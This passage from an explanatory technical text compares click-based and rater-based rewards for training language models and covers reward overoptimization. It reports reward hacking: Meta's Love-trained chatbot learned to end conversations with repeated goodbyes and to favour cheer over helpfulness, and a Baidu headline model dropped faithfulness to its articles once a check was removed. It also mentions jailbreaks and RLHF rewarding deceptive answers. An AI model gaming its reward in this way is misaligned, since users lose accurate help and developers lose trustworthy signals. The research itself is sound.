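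The experiment must have had some chance of showing every text that the new policy might write. Long texts also make the weights unstable. If the new policy makes each word of a 50-word text 10% more likely, the whole text becomes 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely, and a single rating can dominate the average.

Their second method therefore adds a model that predicts ratings, which can learn from a large log. It takes the predicted value of the policy's texts and corrects it with the prediction errors measured in the experiment:

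estimated value = average prediction for the policy's texts + average of w × (rating − prediction)

If a misleading log leads the model to predict 40 for A and 60 for B, the first term is 44. The second is half of 1.6 × 20 minus half of 0.4 × 20, or 12, so the total is still 56. Statisticians call this estimate *doubly robust* because it is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right.

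Lin and colleagues tested this on texts that argued for US support of Hong Kong's democracy protests, by reversing every rating in the predictor's training data. A policy trained only on the predictor's scores, as in ordinary RLHF, became significantly worse. The doubly robust policy improved, which they couldn't explain. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and its agreement with people was low (0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though people agreed with each other even less (0.17). The experiment supports the principle that a little randomized data can protect a model from a bad log, but it is weaker evidence of how much better the texts became.

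### Predictions that guide a live test

Ye and colleagues' LOLA uses a model's predictions to decide which headlines to test most. An ordinary A/B test shows every headline equally often and then switches to the winner, so it wastes many impressions on bad headlines. This matters because news goes stale within a day or two.

LOLA treats a predicted click-through rate as if it came from an earlier test with m impressions. For each headline it computes two optimistic estimates, one from real clicks and one that includes the prediction:

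U₁ = c/n + α · √(log t / n)

U₂ = (c + m·p)/(n + m) + α · √(log t / (n + m))

Here c is the headline's clicks, n its impressions, t the impressions of all headlines so far and p the predicted rate. The square root gives a bonus to headlines with little data, and α sets the size of that bonus. LOLA takes the smaller of the two estimates for each headline and shows the headline with the largest result.

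Suppose four headlines have had equal traffic so far, and the model predicts a 2% click rate for one whose true rate is 1%. Ye and colleagues tuned the parameters to m = 1,000 and α = 0.08. After that headline has had 100 impressions and 1 click, U₁ is 3.0% and U₂ is 2.5%, so LOLA uses U₂, the estimate that includes the prediction. After 500 impressions and 5 clicks, U₁ has fallen to 2.0% and U₂ to 2.2%, so LOLA switches to U₁, which uses only real clicks and so limits the effect of the bad prediction.

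Ye and colleagues simulated visitors from the click-through rates in the Upworthy archive. The table gives LOLA's gain in clicks over three alternatives:

| Average impressions per headline | Over predictions alone | Over adaptive testing without predictions | Over an A/B test, then the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.1% (not significant) | +7.0% | +8.7% |
| 1,000 | +5.0% | +2.2% | +5.1% |

Predictions help most when traffic is low, and testing helps most when it is high. The simulation assumes that a headline's click-through rate stays constant, which may not be true of real news.

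Ye and colleagues concluded that language models can't replace experiments, because their best open model, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, picked the winning headline in only 46.9% of tests. They put the accuracy of random guessing at 33%, although most tests had four or more headlines, which would suggest about 25%. The 46.9% isn't directly comparable to Loghmani's AUC of 0.82 on the same archive, because the two tasks are very different.

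Loghmani kept only the 41,624 pairs with a statistically significant difference in click-through rate. The tests contain at least 140,000 possible pairs, so this removed roughly the 70% with the closest rates. Ye and colleagues kept every test and set the task of picking the single best headline, which often means separating two good ones. The recorded winner may not be the better headline. An average headline got about 3,600 impressions and 48 clicks. With that little data, a headline with a true rate 10% above its rival's would still lose nearly a third of the time, so no model could predict those results reliably.

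Ye and colleagues showed respondents the easier pairs, those with significant differences, and asked which headline was catchier. The 4,571 answers were still about as accurate as guessing. Loghmani's reward model had learned something about clicks that ordinary readers couldn't report.

A company that wants to train on the results of adaptive tests should also record how likely each headline was to appear. If a headline does well in the morning and LOLA shows it more in the evening, when people click more on everything, its average click rate will be too high. Inverse-propensity weighting could correct this if each choice were partly random, but LOLA always shows the headline with the highest estimate. Ye and colleagues also describe a version based on Thompson sampling, which picks headlines partly at random. It got somewhat fewer clicks in their simulations, but its records would be more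 useful for training.

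## What a population metric measures and a rater does not

Even a test with randomly assigned texts and no confounders produces a different kind of label than a rater does. Most of the people counted in a click-through rate saw only one text and had no reason to think about its wording.

### Is a click a preference?

Jiang and colleagues describe AdLlama's training as an extension of RLHF because every impression gives "a small piece of human feedback" and thousands of people in effect rate each ad. This description has some merit. Clicking is voluntary, and the person who clicks is often someone who might buy the product. A rater's label isn't a preference in the everyday sense either, because a contractor following guidelines judges on someone else's behalf.

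But each person who sees the bookshop's ad chooses between visiting the shop and scrolling on. None of them compared the two texts in the preference pair. A click may mean that the reader liked the offer, misunderstood it or touched the screen by accident. A reader who admired the text but already owned the book would scroll past.

Economists call preferences inferred from choices *revealed preferences*. The clicks reveal that some people preferred the bookshop to the next item in their feed at that moment. To conclude anything about the wording, Meta has to compare two groups of people, and chance affects that comparison.

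### How often the better text wins

Suppose the bookshop's two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, and each appears 2,000 times, the minimum for AdLlama's training data. On average, the weaker text gets 62 clicks and the better one 66. But the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 11 clicks, so chance can easily wipe out a lead of 4. With n impressions for each text, and true rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that the better text comes out ahead is roughly:

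P(better text wins) ≈ Φ( (p₂ − p₁) / √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n] )

Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. Here z is 0.36, which gives 64%.

| Impressions per text | Average lead in clicks | Standard deviation of the lead | Better text wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 | 11 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 25 | 79% |
| 20,000 | 40 | 35 | 87% |
| 100,000 | 200 | 79 | 99% |

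Upworthy's tests are near the top of this table. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) uses 3,603 paired tests from the Upworthy archive, with a median of 3,178 impressions per headline. At Upworthy's typical click rate of about 1.3%, one headline's true click rate would have to be about 30% higher than the other's for the test to pick the better headline nine times in ten.

Jiang and colleagues argue that a CTR is less noisy than a label from a handful of annotators. That depends on how far apart the texts' true click rates are. If the rates were 3% and 4%, 2,000 impressions each would identify the better text 96% of the time. If they were 3.1% and 3.3%, a rater's label would probably be more consistent. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which implies that each picked the more popular answer about 84% of the time, if every pair was equally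 hard and they chose independently. With rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, the bookshop would need about 15,000 impressions per text to match that 84%. However, the answer most contractors prefer may not be the one that gets more clicks.

Noisy labels also make a reward model look worse than it is. Let q be the chance that a label names the better text and a the chance that the reward model does. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

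measured accuracy = a·q + (1 − a)(1 − q)

Suppose every pair in Meta's data were like the bookshop's, with q at 64%. Even a perfect reward model would then score only 64%, and the 57% that AdLlama's reward model scored would mean a true accuracy of 75%. If every pair instead had 20,000 impressions per text, 57% would mean a true accuracy of only 59%. Real pairs vary in both traffic and gap, so the 57% alone can't show how good the reward model was.

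Random errors do less harm to training than to measurement, because over many similar pairs the better text still wins most comparisons.

A company can measure the noise with an A/A test, which shows the same text to two random groups. If the bookshop did this with 2,000 impressions per group, the two click counts would differ by at least four about three-quarters of the time, so a four-click lead is very weak evidence that one text is better than another.

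One response is to throw away close results. In *Combining A/A Data and LLMs for Improved Content Evaluation*, Shankar and Fiterau kept only the Upworthy headlines whose click rates differed at a significance level of 0.10. But with the bookshop's rates and 2,000 impressions per text, only about one test in eight would pass such a filter, and the worse text would still win nearly a fifth of those. Filtering also leaves few examples for training the reward model to tell similar texts apart.

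### What the winner leaves out

A preference pair omits the amount of evidence and the overall quality of the two texts, as well as the size of the gap. A lead of 66 clicks to 62 counts the same as one of 660 to 620. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that a model should imitate both answers if both are good and neither if both are bad. A label that records only the winner doesn't distinguish these cases.

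The amount of traffic nevertheless affects the scores. The Bradley-Terry score gap is 0.58 if the bookshop's better text wins 64% of tests and 1.92 if it wins 87%, even though the texts and their true rates are the same and only the number of impressions differs. A policy trained on these scores would favor the better text much more strongly in the second case. Caution about thin evidence is sensible, but this reward doesn't separate the amount of evidence from the quality of the text.

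Pairs with trivial differences can also take up much of the training. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example with two pairs. In the first, one option is much better, and the model gives it a 50% chance of winning. In the second, the options are almost equal, and the model gives the slightly better one an 8% chance. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss corrects each score gap in proportion to the model's error, which is 0.50 for the first pair and 0.92 for the second, so the almost equal pair gets nearly twice the correction.

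That paper's remedy is to give more weight to pairs with larger gaps. This works well when a program can calculate each option's quality exactly, but measured click rates are only estimates. In the bookshop's test, the measured gap has a standard error of 0.56 percentage points, nearly three times the true gap of 0.2. Weighting by the measured gap would emphasize lucky results unless the weights also accounted for the number of impressions.

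Viano and colleagues add the size of the gap to the training loss. In one of their methods, with g as the gap between the model's scores and d as the measured gap between ratings, the loss for each pair is:

loss = −log[1 / (1 + exp(−g))] + (d − g)² / (2V)

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second moves the model's gap toward the measured gap, with a strength that depends on V, the variance of the measurement error. Viano and colleagues prove that accurately measured gaps speed up learning and that moderate errors don't undo the benefit. Their methods also beat DPO on two chatbot benchmarks.

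Click data suit this approach in one respect, because a company can calculate V from the number of clicks. But the derivation assumes that, for a given pair of answers, the winner and the measured gap are independent evidence. With clicks, the winner is the text with the higher measured rate, so the first term counts the same evidence again.

A more direct solution is to skip the winner and fit the clicks themselves. The *binomial likelihood* treats each impression as a coin toss that comes up "click" with some probability, and training makes the recorded clicks as probable as possible. When clicks are rare, this is almost the same as using Bradley-Terry with every click as a vote. If texts A and B had n(A) and n(B) impressions, then:

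P(a click came from A) = n(A)·exp(r(A)) / [n(A)·exp(r(A)) + n(B)·exp(r(B))]

In the bookshop's earlier test, A got 66 clicks from 2,000 impressions and B got 93 from 3,000. If A and B had equal scores, A should get 40% of the clicks, because it had 40% of the impressions. It got 41.5%, which best fits a score gap of 0.06. Ten times the traffic at the same click rates would give the same gap, based on ten times as many clicks. A gap of 0.69 always means that one click rate is double the other.

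Jiang and colleagues rejected a *pointwise* reward model in favor of a *pairwise* one. The pointwise model also predicted click rates, but it had to learn which kinds of ad get clicks. Giving each ad its own baseline removes that task, and the formula above does this implicitly by comparing only texts for the same ad. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) uses such a baseline to turn headline scores into predicted click rates, choosing it so that the predicted clicks add up to the real total. Jiang and colleagues don't report trying such a baseline.

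The noise may also differ from text to text. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025), a paper on the queries a chatbot suggests to users, reports that filtering could not remove all the noise from click-based pairs. One of its reward models therefore gives each suggestion a bell curve of possible scores instead of a single number.

### Averages and majorities

With unlimited traffic the noise would disappear, but a click-through rate and a set of raters could still disagree about which text is better. Suppose a tenth of the readers are enthusiasts for the subject of text A:

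| | Share of readers | Chance of clicking A | Chance of clicking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 10% | 40% | 3% |
| Everyone else | 90% | 1% | 3% |
| All readers | 100% | 4.9% | 3% |

Text A has a much higher CTR than text B, although nine in ten readers are more likely to click B. If the company asked readers to compare the texts, and each chose the one they were more likely to click, B would win 90% of the comparisons. A reward model trained on those answers would score B higher than A by log 9, or about 2.2.

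Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study this problem for raters. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as who made the choice. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Those customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

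In a made-up example, the information is worth 10 points to the poorest 20% of students and −1 point to the others, whom it annoys. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 points, but it loses 80% of the comparisons.

With more than two options, pooled comparisons don't simply follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule from the 18th century. An option's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other options. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A:

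| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Answer B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Answer C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B gets the highest score because nobody ranks it last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as a tendency to favor compromises over answers that divide people. The result also depends on which answers are in the pool. Without C, which every rater ranks below B, A would win. A click-through rate from a randomized test doesn't have this problem, because adding a third text wouldn't change how often people click the first two.

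Meta's reward model combines both kinds of aggregation. It compares averages within each pair, taken over everyone who saw the two texts, and counts wins across pairs. Suppose that phrasing an ad as a question raises CTR by 0.1 percentage points for nine ads and lowers it by 2 points for a tenth. Questions then lower CTR by an average of 0.11 points over the ten ads. But with enough traffic, they win 90% of the pairs, so the reward model will favor them unless it can identify ads like the tenth.

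Neither aggregation method is always better. An average gives weight to a minority with a lot at stake, such as the low-income students, but it would also let a few fanatics outweigh everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### How much comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far comparisons can lead a model away from the best average outcome. They assume that each user values every answer between 0 and 1, and they define *distortion* as:

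distortion = best possible average value / average value under the trained policy

A method's distortion is the ratio of the value users could have had to the value they get, for whichever population of users makes that ratio largest. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the value they could have had.

In the model, each user chooses between two answers by a personal Bradley-Terry rule. A user who values the answers at u and v picks the first with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−k(u − v))), where k sets how reliably people choose what they value more. With k at 5, a user who values the first answer at 1 and the second at 0 picks the first 99% of the time.

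Now suppose that a fifth of users value answer A at 1 and all the other answers at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Against any other answer, A wins 99% of the minority's choices and 38% of the majority's:

0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 38% ≈ 50%

All the other comparisons are also ties, so the data don't distinguish A from the others. But A's average value is 0.2, and each of the others' is 0.08. The comparisons don't reflect this difference because the minority's choices can't be ten times as lopsided as the majority's, even though it has ten times as much at stake.

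Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(k/2) · (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ)

This is 1.08 when k is 1 and 2.5 when k is 5. More comparisons of the same kind don't help. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves the related result that no method can learn to rank answers by their average value without some information about who made each choice.

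Nash learning, an alternative to RLHF, reaches this limit. It trains a policy that no other policy within the allowed distance of the starting model would beat in a vote. RLHF can do much worse, and in some cases its distortion grows exponentially with k. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers that people compared and the answers the starting model tends to write. They show that without this mismatch, a version of RLHF with capped rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. The standard recipe is close to this case because the starting model writes the answers that raters compare.

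These are worst cases, and ordinary disagreements may cause much smaller losses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Nash learning had a distortion of only 1.28, even for the worst-served group. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced this to 1.08.

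Clicks could avoid the problem if people's chance of clicking were proportional to how much they benefited. Gölz and colleagues cite an earlier result about voting: if each person votes for an option with a probability equal to its value to them, the vote total is an unbiased estimate of total value. Clicks on randomly assigned texts have the same form, so under that condition CTR would rank texts by average benefit. In the example above, it would pick out A immediately. But CTR preserves how strongly people are inclined to click, which may have little to do with how much they benefit. An enthusiast who clicks 40% of the time may gain little from each visit, while someone who rarely clicks may find a job through one ad.

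Raters can also report how strongly they prefer one answer to another, if asked. Whitfill and Slocum (*Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, 2025) collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for better answers. They argue that a developer who knows only which answer won each comparison can't decide, for example, whether to fix a factual error in one answer or improve the style of another. Training on the amounts as well as the winners led to better results on chatbot benchmarks than training on the winners alone.

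### Reasons, refusals and people outside the data

Raters can explain their choices. If they keep writing that the livelier of two ads mentions a discount that doesn't exist, the advertiser can correct the text and the developer can rewrite the guidelines. The click data would show only that the livelier ad got more clicks. Raters can also reject both ads when both are false, but a comparison of click-through rates would still favor one of them.

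Developers can use guidelines to ask raters for qualities that users might not reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot answers and others the less harmful. They trained one reward model on each part and tested both on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, and the one trained on harmlessness did so in 3.7%. A model trained on clicks would be unlikely to learn this distinction, since a person who asks for a harmful answer is likely to be pleased to get it.

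Raters can also consider people who never see the output. An ad that falsely suggests a rival's car seat is unsafe may get many clicks. The click-through rate doesn't measure the harm to the rival company or to parents who throw away a good car seat, but a rater can object on their behalf.

Each of these advantages depends on how developers use the ratings. Standard preference pairs omit raters' reasons, and a reward model has no information about which guidelines raters applied to each choice unless someone records them. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on the pooled helpfulness and harmlessness data, it scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of jailbreaks. They reduced this to 13.4% by estimating a range of scores for each answer and comparing answers by the low end of their ranges.

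Raters also have to guess how things will turn out. A confident answer about which laptop to buy may please a rater who will never own the laptop. *RLHS* (2025) argues that RLHF can reward inaccurate or deceptive answers because the answer itself influences the rater's prediction. It instead simulates what happens after the answer and collects the judgment in hindsight. A metric such as sales or returned goods records real consequences, but only those the company counts. Ye and colleagues' headline survey showed that raters can also be poor at predicting clicks.

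A small group of contractors can't represent everyone who uses a product or is affected by it. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) criticizes companies for claiming that a model shares human values because crowd-workers ranked its answers as helpful, harmless and honest. The paper calls the method "woefully insufficient" for making AI safe or ethical. Clicks at least come from the product's own users, who far outnumber the raters any company could afford to hire.

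Raters may also have a reason to lie. In the example with five raters, B wins although three of them prefer A. If those three pretend that B is the worst answer, B's Borda count falls from 70% to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. A contractor paid by the hour has little reason to do this, but a group that cares about the outcome might.

Users can also act strategically, though doing so is a burden. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) considers someone who wants calm music for work but listens longer when livelier music comes on. A platform that maximizes listening time will play the lively music. If the person listens to it three times as long, then under the paper's model they have to reject it more than two-thirds of the time for calm music to become the better choice for the platform.

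## Limiting how far the model exploits the learned reward

Every reward model gives some outputs higher scores than they deserve, whether it learned from raters, reactions or clicks. Training then makes those outputs more common. To limit this, developers can train less, reward other qualities too, or build a reward model with fewer errors.

### The overoptimization curves

To measure the problem, researchers need to know the true quality of a very large number of outputs, and human labels for that many are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth, and called it the "gold" reward model. They used its scores to pick the winner in each of 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on these pairs. They then optimized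 a policy against each of these models and graded the results with the gold model.

The smaller model's score kept rising during optimization, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. They tried best-of-n sampling, in which the smaller reward model picks one of n answers, and reinforcement learning with PPO:

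best-of-n sampling: gold score = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b·log d)

The starting model scores 0. Roughly speaking, a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how soon the smaller model's errors outweigh the gains. In an invented case with a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n sampling gives:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
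| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is no better here than choosing from six, because a larger pool contains more answers that the reward model badly overrates. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with an experiment up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model.

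Random noise in the reward model can't easily explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the learned score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves centered on 0. Then:

expected gold score = learned score × gold variance / (gold variance + noise variance)

If the two variances are equal, outputs with a learned score of 4 have an average gold score of 2, and outputs with a learned score of 6 have an average of 3. The average gold score rises only half as much as the learned score, but the gain never reverses. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mostly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may keep raising its score for length after extra length has stopped helping. For a company that trains on clicks, this suggests that noisy labels reduce the gain, while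 unfamiliar text can make the ads worse than before.

Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes should help the reward model score unfamiliar text more accurately. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, would add b·d·log k to the final gold score. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that the coefficients a and b stay the same in every round.

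These experiments measure only the gap between a reward model's scores and the labels it learned from. For a model that writes ads, the gold score corresponds to real clicks. The curves can therefore describe how real clicks fall while predicted clicks rise, but they don't cover cases where sales fall even though real clicks are rising.

### What later work changed

DPO and similar methods overoptimize too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgments and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these methods well. A quadratic in d, the form they used for best-of-n sampling, fit about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the fact that quality rises and then falls.

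Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their model, the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the average gain over the starting model can't exceed:

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The best of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is about σ√(2 log N) above the average. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so they can't support a larger gain than picking the best of those that suit the prompt.

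The limit rises slowly with more data. With p at 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by 37%, and increasing it further to the 7 million pairs used for AdLlama raises the limit by another 11%. The KL divergence that a developer allows should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, by only about 0.7 for each doubling.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score each smaller model could reach closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit). Plain log M fit nearly as well (0.990), but a straight line in M fit badly (0.571). The rule also held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, close to the error rate for the bookshop's two texts at 2,000 impressions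 each. But they only selected or reweighted answers that the starting model had already written. They did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, which can produce text much further from the reward model's data.

### Love reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with real users. Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a response to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one.

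The researchers chose this signal partly because it was linked to retention, which they defined as being active between 8 and 14 days after first using the chatbot. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up clicks and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down clicks. These estimates adjust for how many prompts people sent and how often they generated images that day.

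This is weak evidence that *causing* more hearts would keep users, since people who like the chatbot may both leave hearts and come back. The effect would also be tiny if the share refers to a user's messages. Meta's largest later increase was from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%, which at 8% per 10 points would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

#### Predicting hearts

The reward model, P[Love], was trained on one million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of a conversation, the chatbot's response, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for no heart. Han and colleagues added examples with hearts until such examples made up 10% of the data. The data contained no preference pairs, so the model could learn which conversations attract hearts as well as which responses do.

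To check whether single labels can replace pairs, the researchers took a public set of paired answers, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labeled it as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at ranking two answers than one trained on the pairs. However, because the answers were kept at random, the label could not be predicted from the prompt alone. This isn't true of Meta's logs, where users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so a user's "thank you" may predict a heart almost regardless of the reply.

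P[Love] reached an AUC of 0.85 on later conversations. Some of that accuracy probably comes from recognizing friendly conversations, which doesn't help in choosing between two replies.

In a second check, Han and colleagues compared whole chatbots. They gave the same 10,000 prompts to ten candidate versions of the chatbot, averaged each version's P[Love] scores, and compared the averages with changes in the Love rate in past A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, and even with only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. This is good evidence that P[Love] can help Meta decide which chatbot to release, but weaker evidence that P[Love] is safe to train on, because none of the ten versions had been trained on it.

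#### Three rewards and two weights

Han and colleagues then trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on three rewards. Raters' comparisons supplied a helpfulness reward and a safety reward, and P[Love] supplied the third. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score, with a KL penalty to limit drift. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on Love varied:

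| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the helpfulness losses as 4% and 16%. The differences in score are more informative than these percentages, which mean little because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, the moderate model's drop of 0.07 means that raters would prefer the baseline's answer about 52% of the time, and the aggressive model's drop of 0.25 means they would prefer it about 56% of the time. People might judge the answers differently from the reward model.

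The live test randomly assigned users to one of the three models and covered at least a million prompts for each. The reported 95% confidence intervals imply that Love reactions rose by 0.7% to 18.7% with the moderate model and by 18.7% to 37.4% with the aggressive one. These intervals are too narrow because they treat every prompt as independent, whereas Meta randomized users, and one user can leave many Love reactions. If each user sent ten prompts and the correlation between reactions from the same user were 0.05, the standard errors would be about 20% larger, and the p-value for the moderate model would rise from 0.034 to about 0.08. The aggressive model's gain would still be far too large to attribute to chance.

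#### Saying goodbye

The aggressive model learned to end conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye again and again. It learned this because messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Both Love-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The extra goodbyes explain little of the gain, though. If a message with "bye" was also twice as likely to get a heart in the live test, they would account for only about 2 points of the 28% increase. Most of it probably came from a more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues found both with a sentiment classifier and by reading the responses. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Some users may prefer a warmer chatbot, but the gain isn't evidence that it gave better information,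 since P[Love] was a poor measure of whether responses were factual or false.

Chai's reward models made conversations longer, while Meta's pushed the chatbot toward ending them. Han and colleagues chose Love partly because it correlated with retention, but they don't report whether users of the new models came back more often.

### Adding other rewards and conditions

The evidence for remedies is uneven. Meta's test compared different strengths of the same reward on live users, but most other comparisons use stored data or a gold reward model.

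Lowering the weight on a risky reward is the simplest remedy, and Han and colleagues found it effective in practice. They saw no repeated goodbyes from their moderate model, which was trained with a lower weight than their aggressive model. But the moderate model got only about a third of the aggressive model's gain in Love reactions, and it still had more than a quarter of the loss in helpfulness and three-fifths of the increase in the use of "bye". The lower weight reduced the good effects along with the bad ones.

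The problem may be partly that each of Meta's rewards had its own set of prompts. The helpfulness reward model did not score answers to prompts in the Love set, so an abrupt goodbye was not directly penalized there. Han and colleagues suggest giving the Love reward only to answers that also score high on helpfulness, so that a goodbye would earn it when the user is leaving but not when the user has just said hello. They leave this for future work.

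Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, tested something close to it at Baidu, the Chinese search company. Their model writes several headlines for each article. A reward model trained on 8 million pairs of headlines predicts which will get more clicks, and another model checks that each headline is safe and consistent with the article. Each headline's reward is a weighted sum of its predicted clicks, the result of the check, its length and its difference from the editor's headline, plus a bonus for variety across the set. The check acts as a penalty within the sum, although Chen and colleagues call it a hard constraint. Because they cap the predicted-click term, a large enough penalty would always outweigh that term.

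They then removed the check and trained the model again:

| Training | Predicted-click score | Support from the article | Overlap with the editor's headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 9.16 | 75.7 | 44.1 |
| Full reward | 11.38 | 80.2 | 30.9 |
| Full reward without the check | 12.79 | 47.3 | 11.7 |

The middle column comes from a language model that judges whether the article supports the headline. Without the check, predicted clicks reached 12.79, but support from the article fell sharply. With it, the model kept about three-fifths of the gain in predicted clicks over the imitation model, and its headlines were more faithful than the imitation model's. This is strong evidence for grading each output on both clicks and accuracy.

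The comparison used stored articles, so it can't show whether readers would have clicked more on the unfaithful headlines. The full system ran live, with another model choosing a headline for each user. Click-through rate was 2.57% higher than with the editors' headlines, and dwell time was 0.87% higher. Chen and colleagues take the longer dwell time as a sign that the headlines were not clickbait, but they don't define dwell time precisely. If it is total reading time, the time per click fell by about 2%, which would slightly weaken their case.

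A publisher can use a second reward to protect its editorial position as well as its accuracy. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) studies how to make news text more engaging while keeping its political slant in line with the publisher's policy.

All these methods require developers to know what might go wrong. Chen and colleagues could check for unfaithful headlines because every newsroom knows about them. Fewer people would have thought to penalize "bye" before seeing the results. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that a hard constraint can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than a general limit on training, and this is probably right for exploits that developers have identified.

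### Penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty needs no such list, because it discourages every kind of change from the starting model. But when Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from that model. Training with a penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early without one. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

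A developer can also change the model that the penalty compares the policy with. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes *reference resets*, which periodically replace that model with the current policy. The policy then stays close to its recent outputs at each stage but can move far from the starting model overall. In a summarization experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model, weakening the penalty over time gave better gold scores than keeping it fixed, and resets did better still. The paper's explanation is that resets keep the policy near outputs that the reward model scores accurately. The result comes from a small model and a gold reward, so it may not carry over to a large model trained on clicks.

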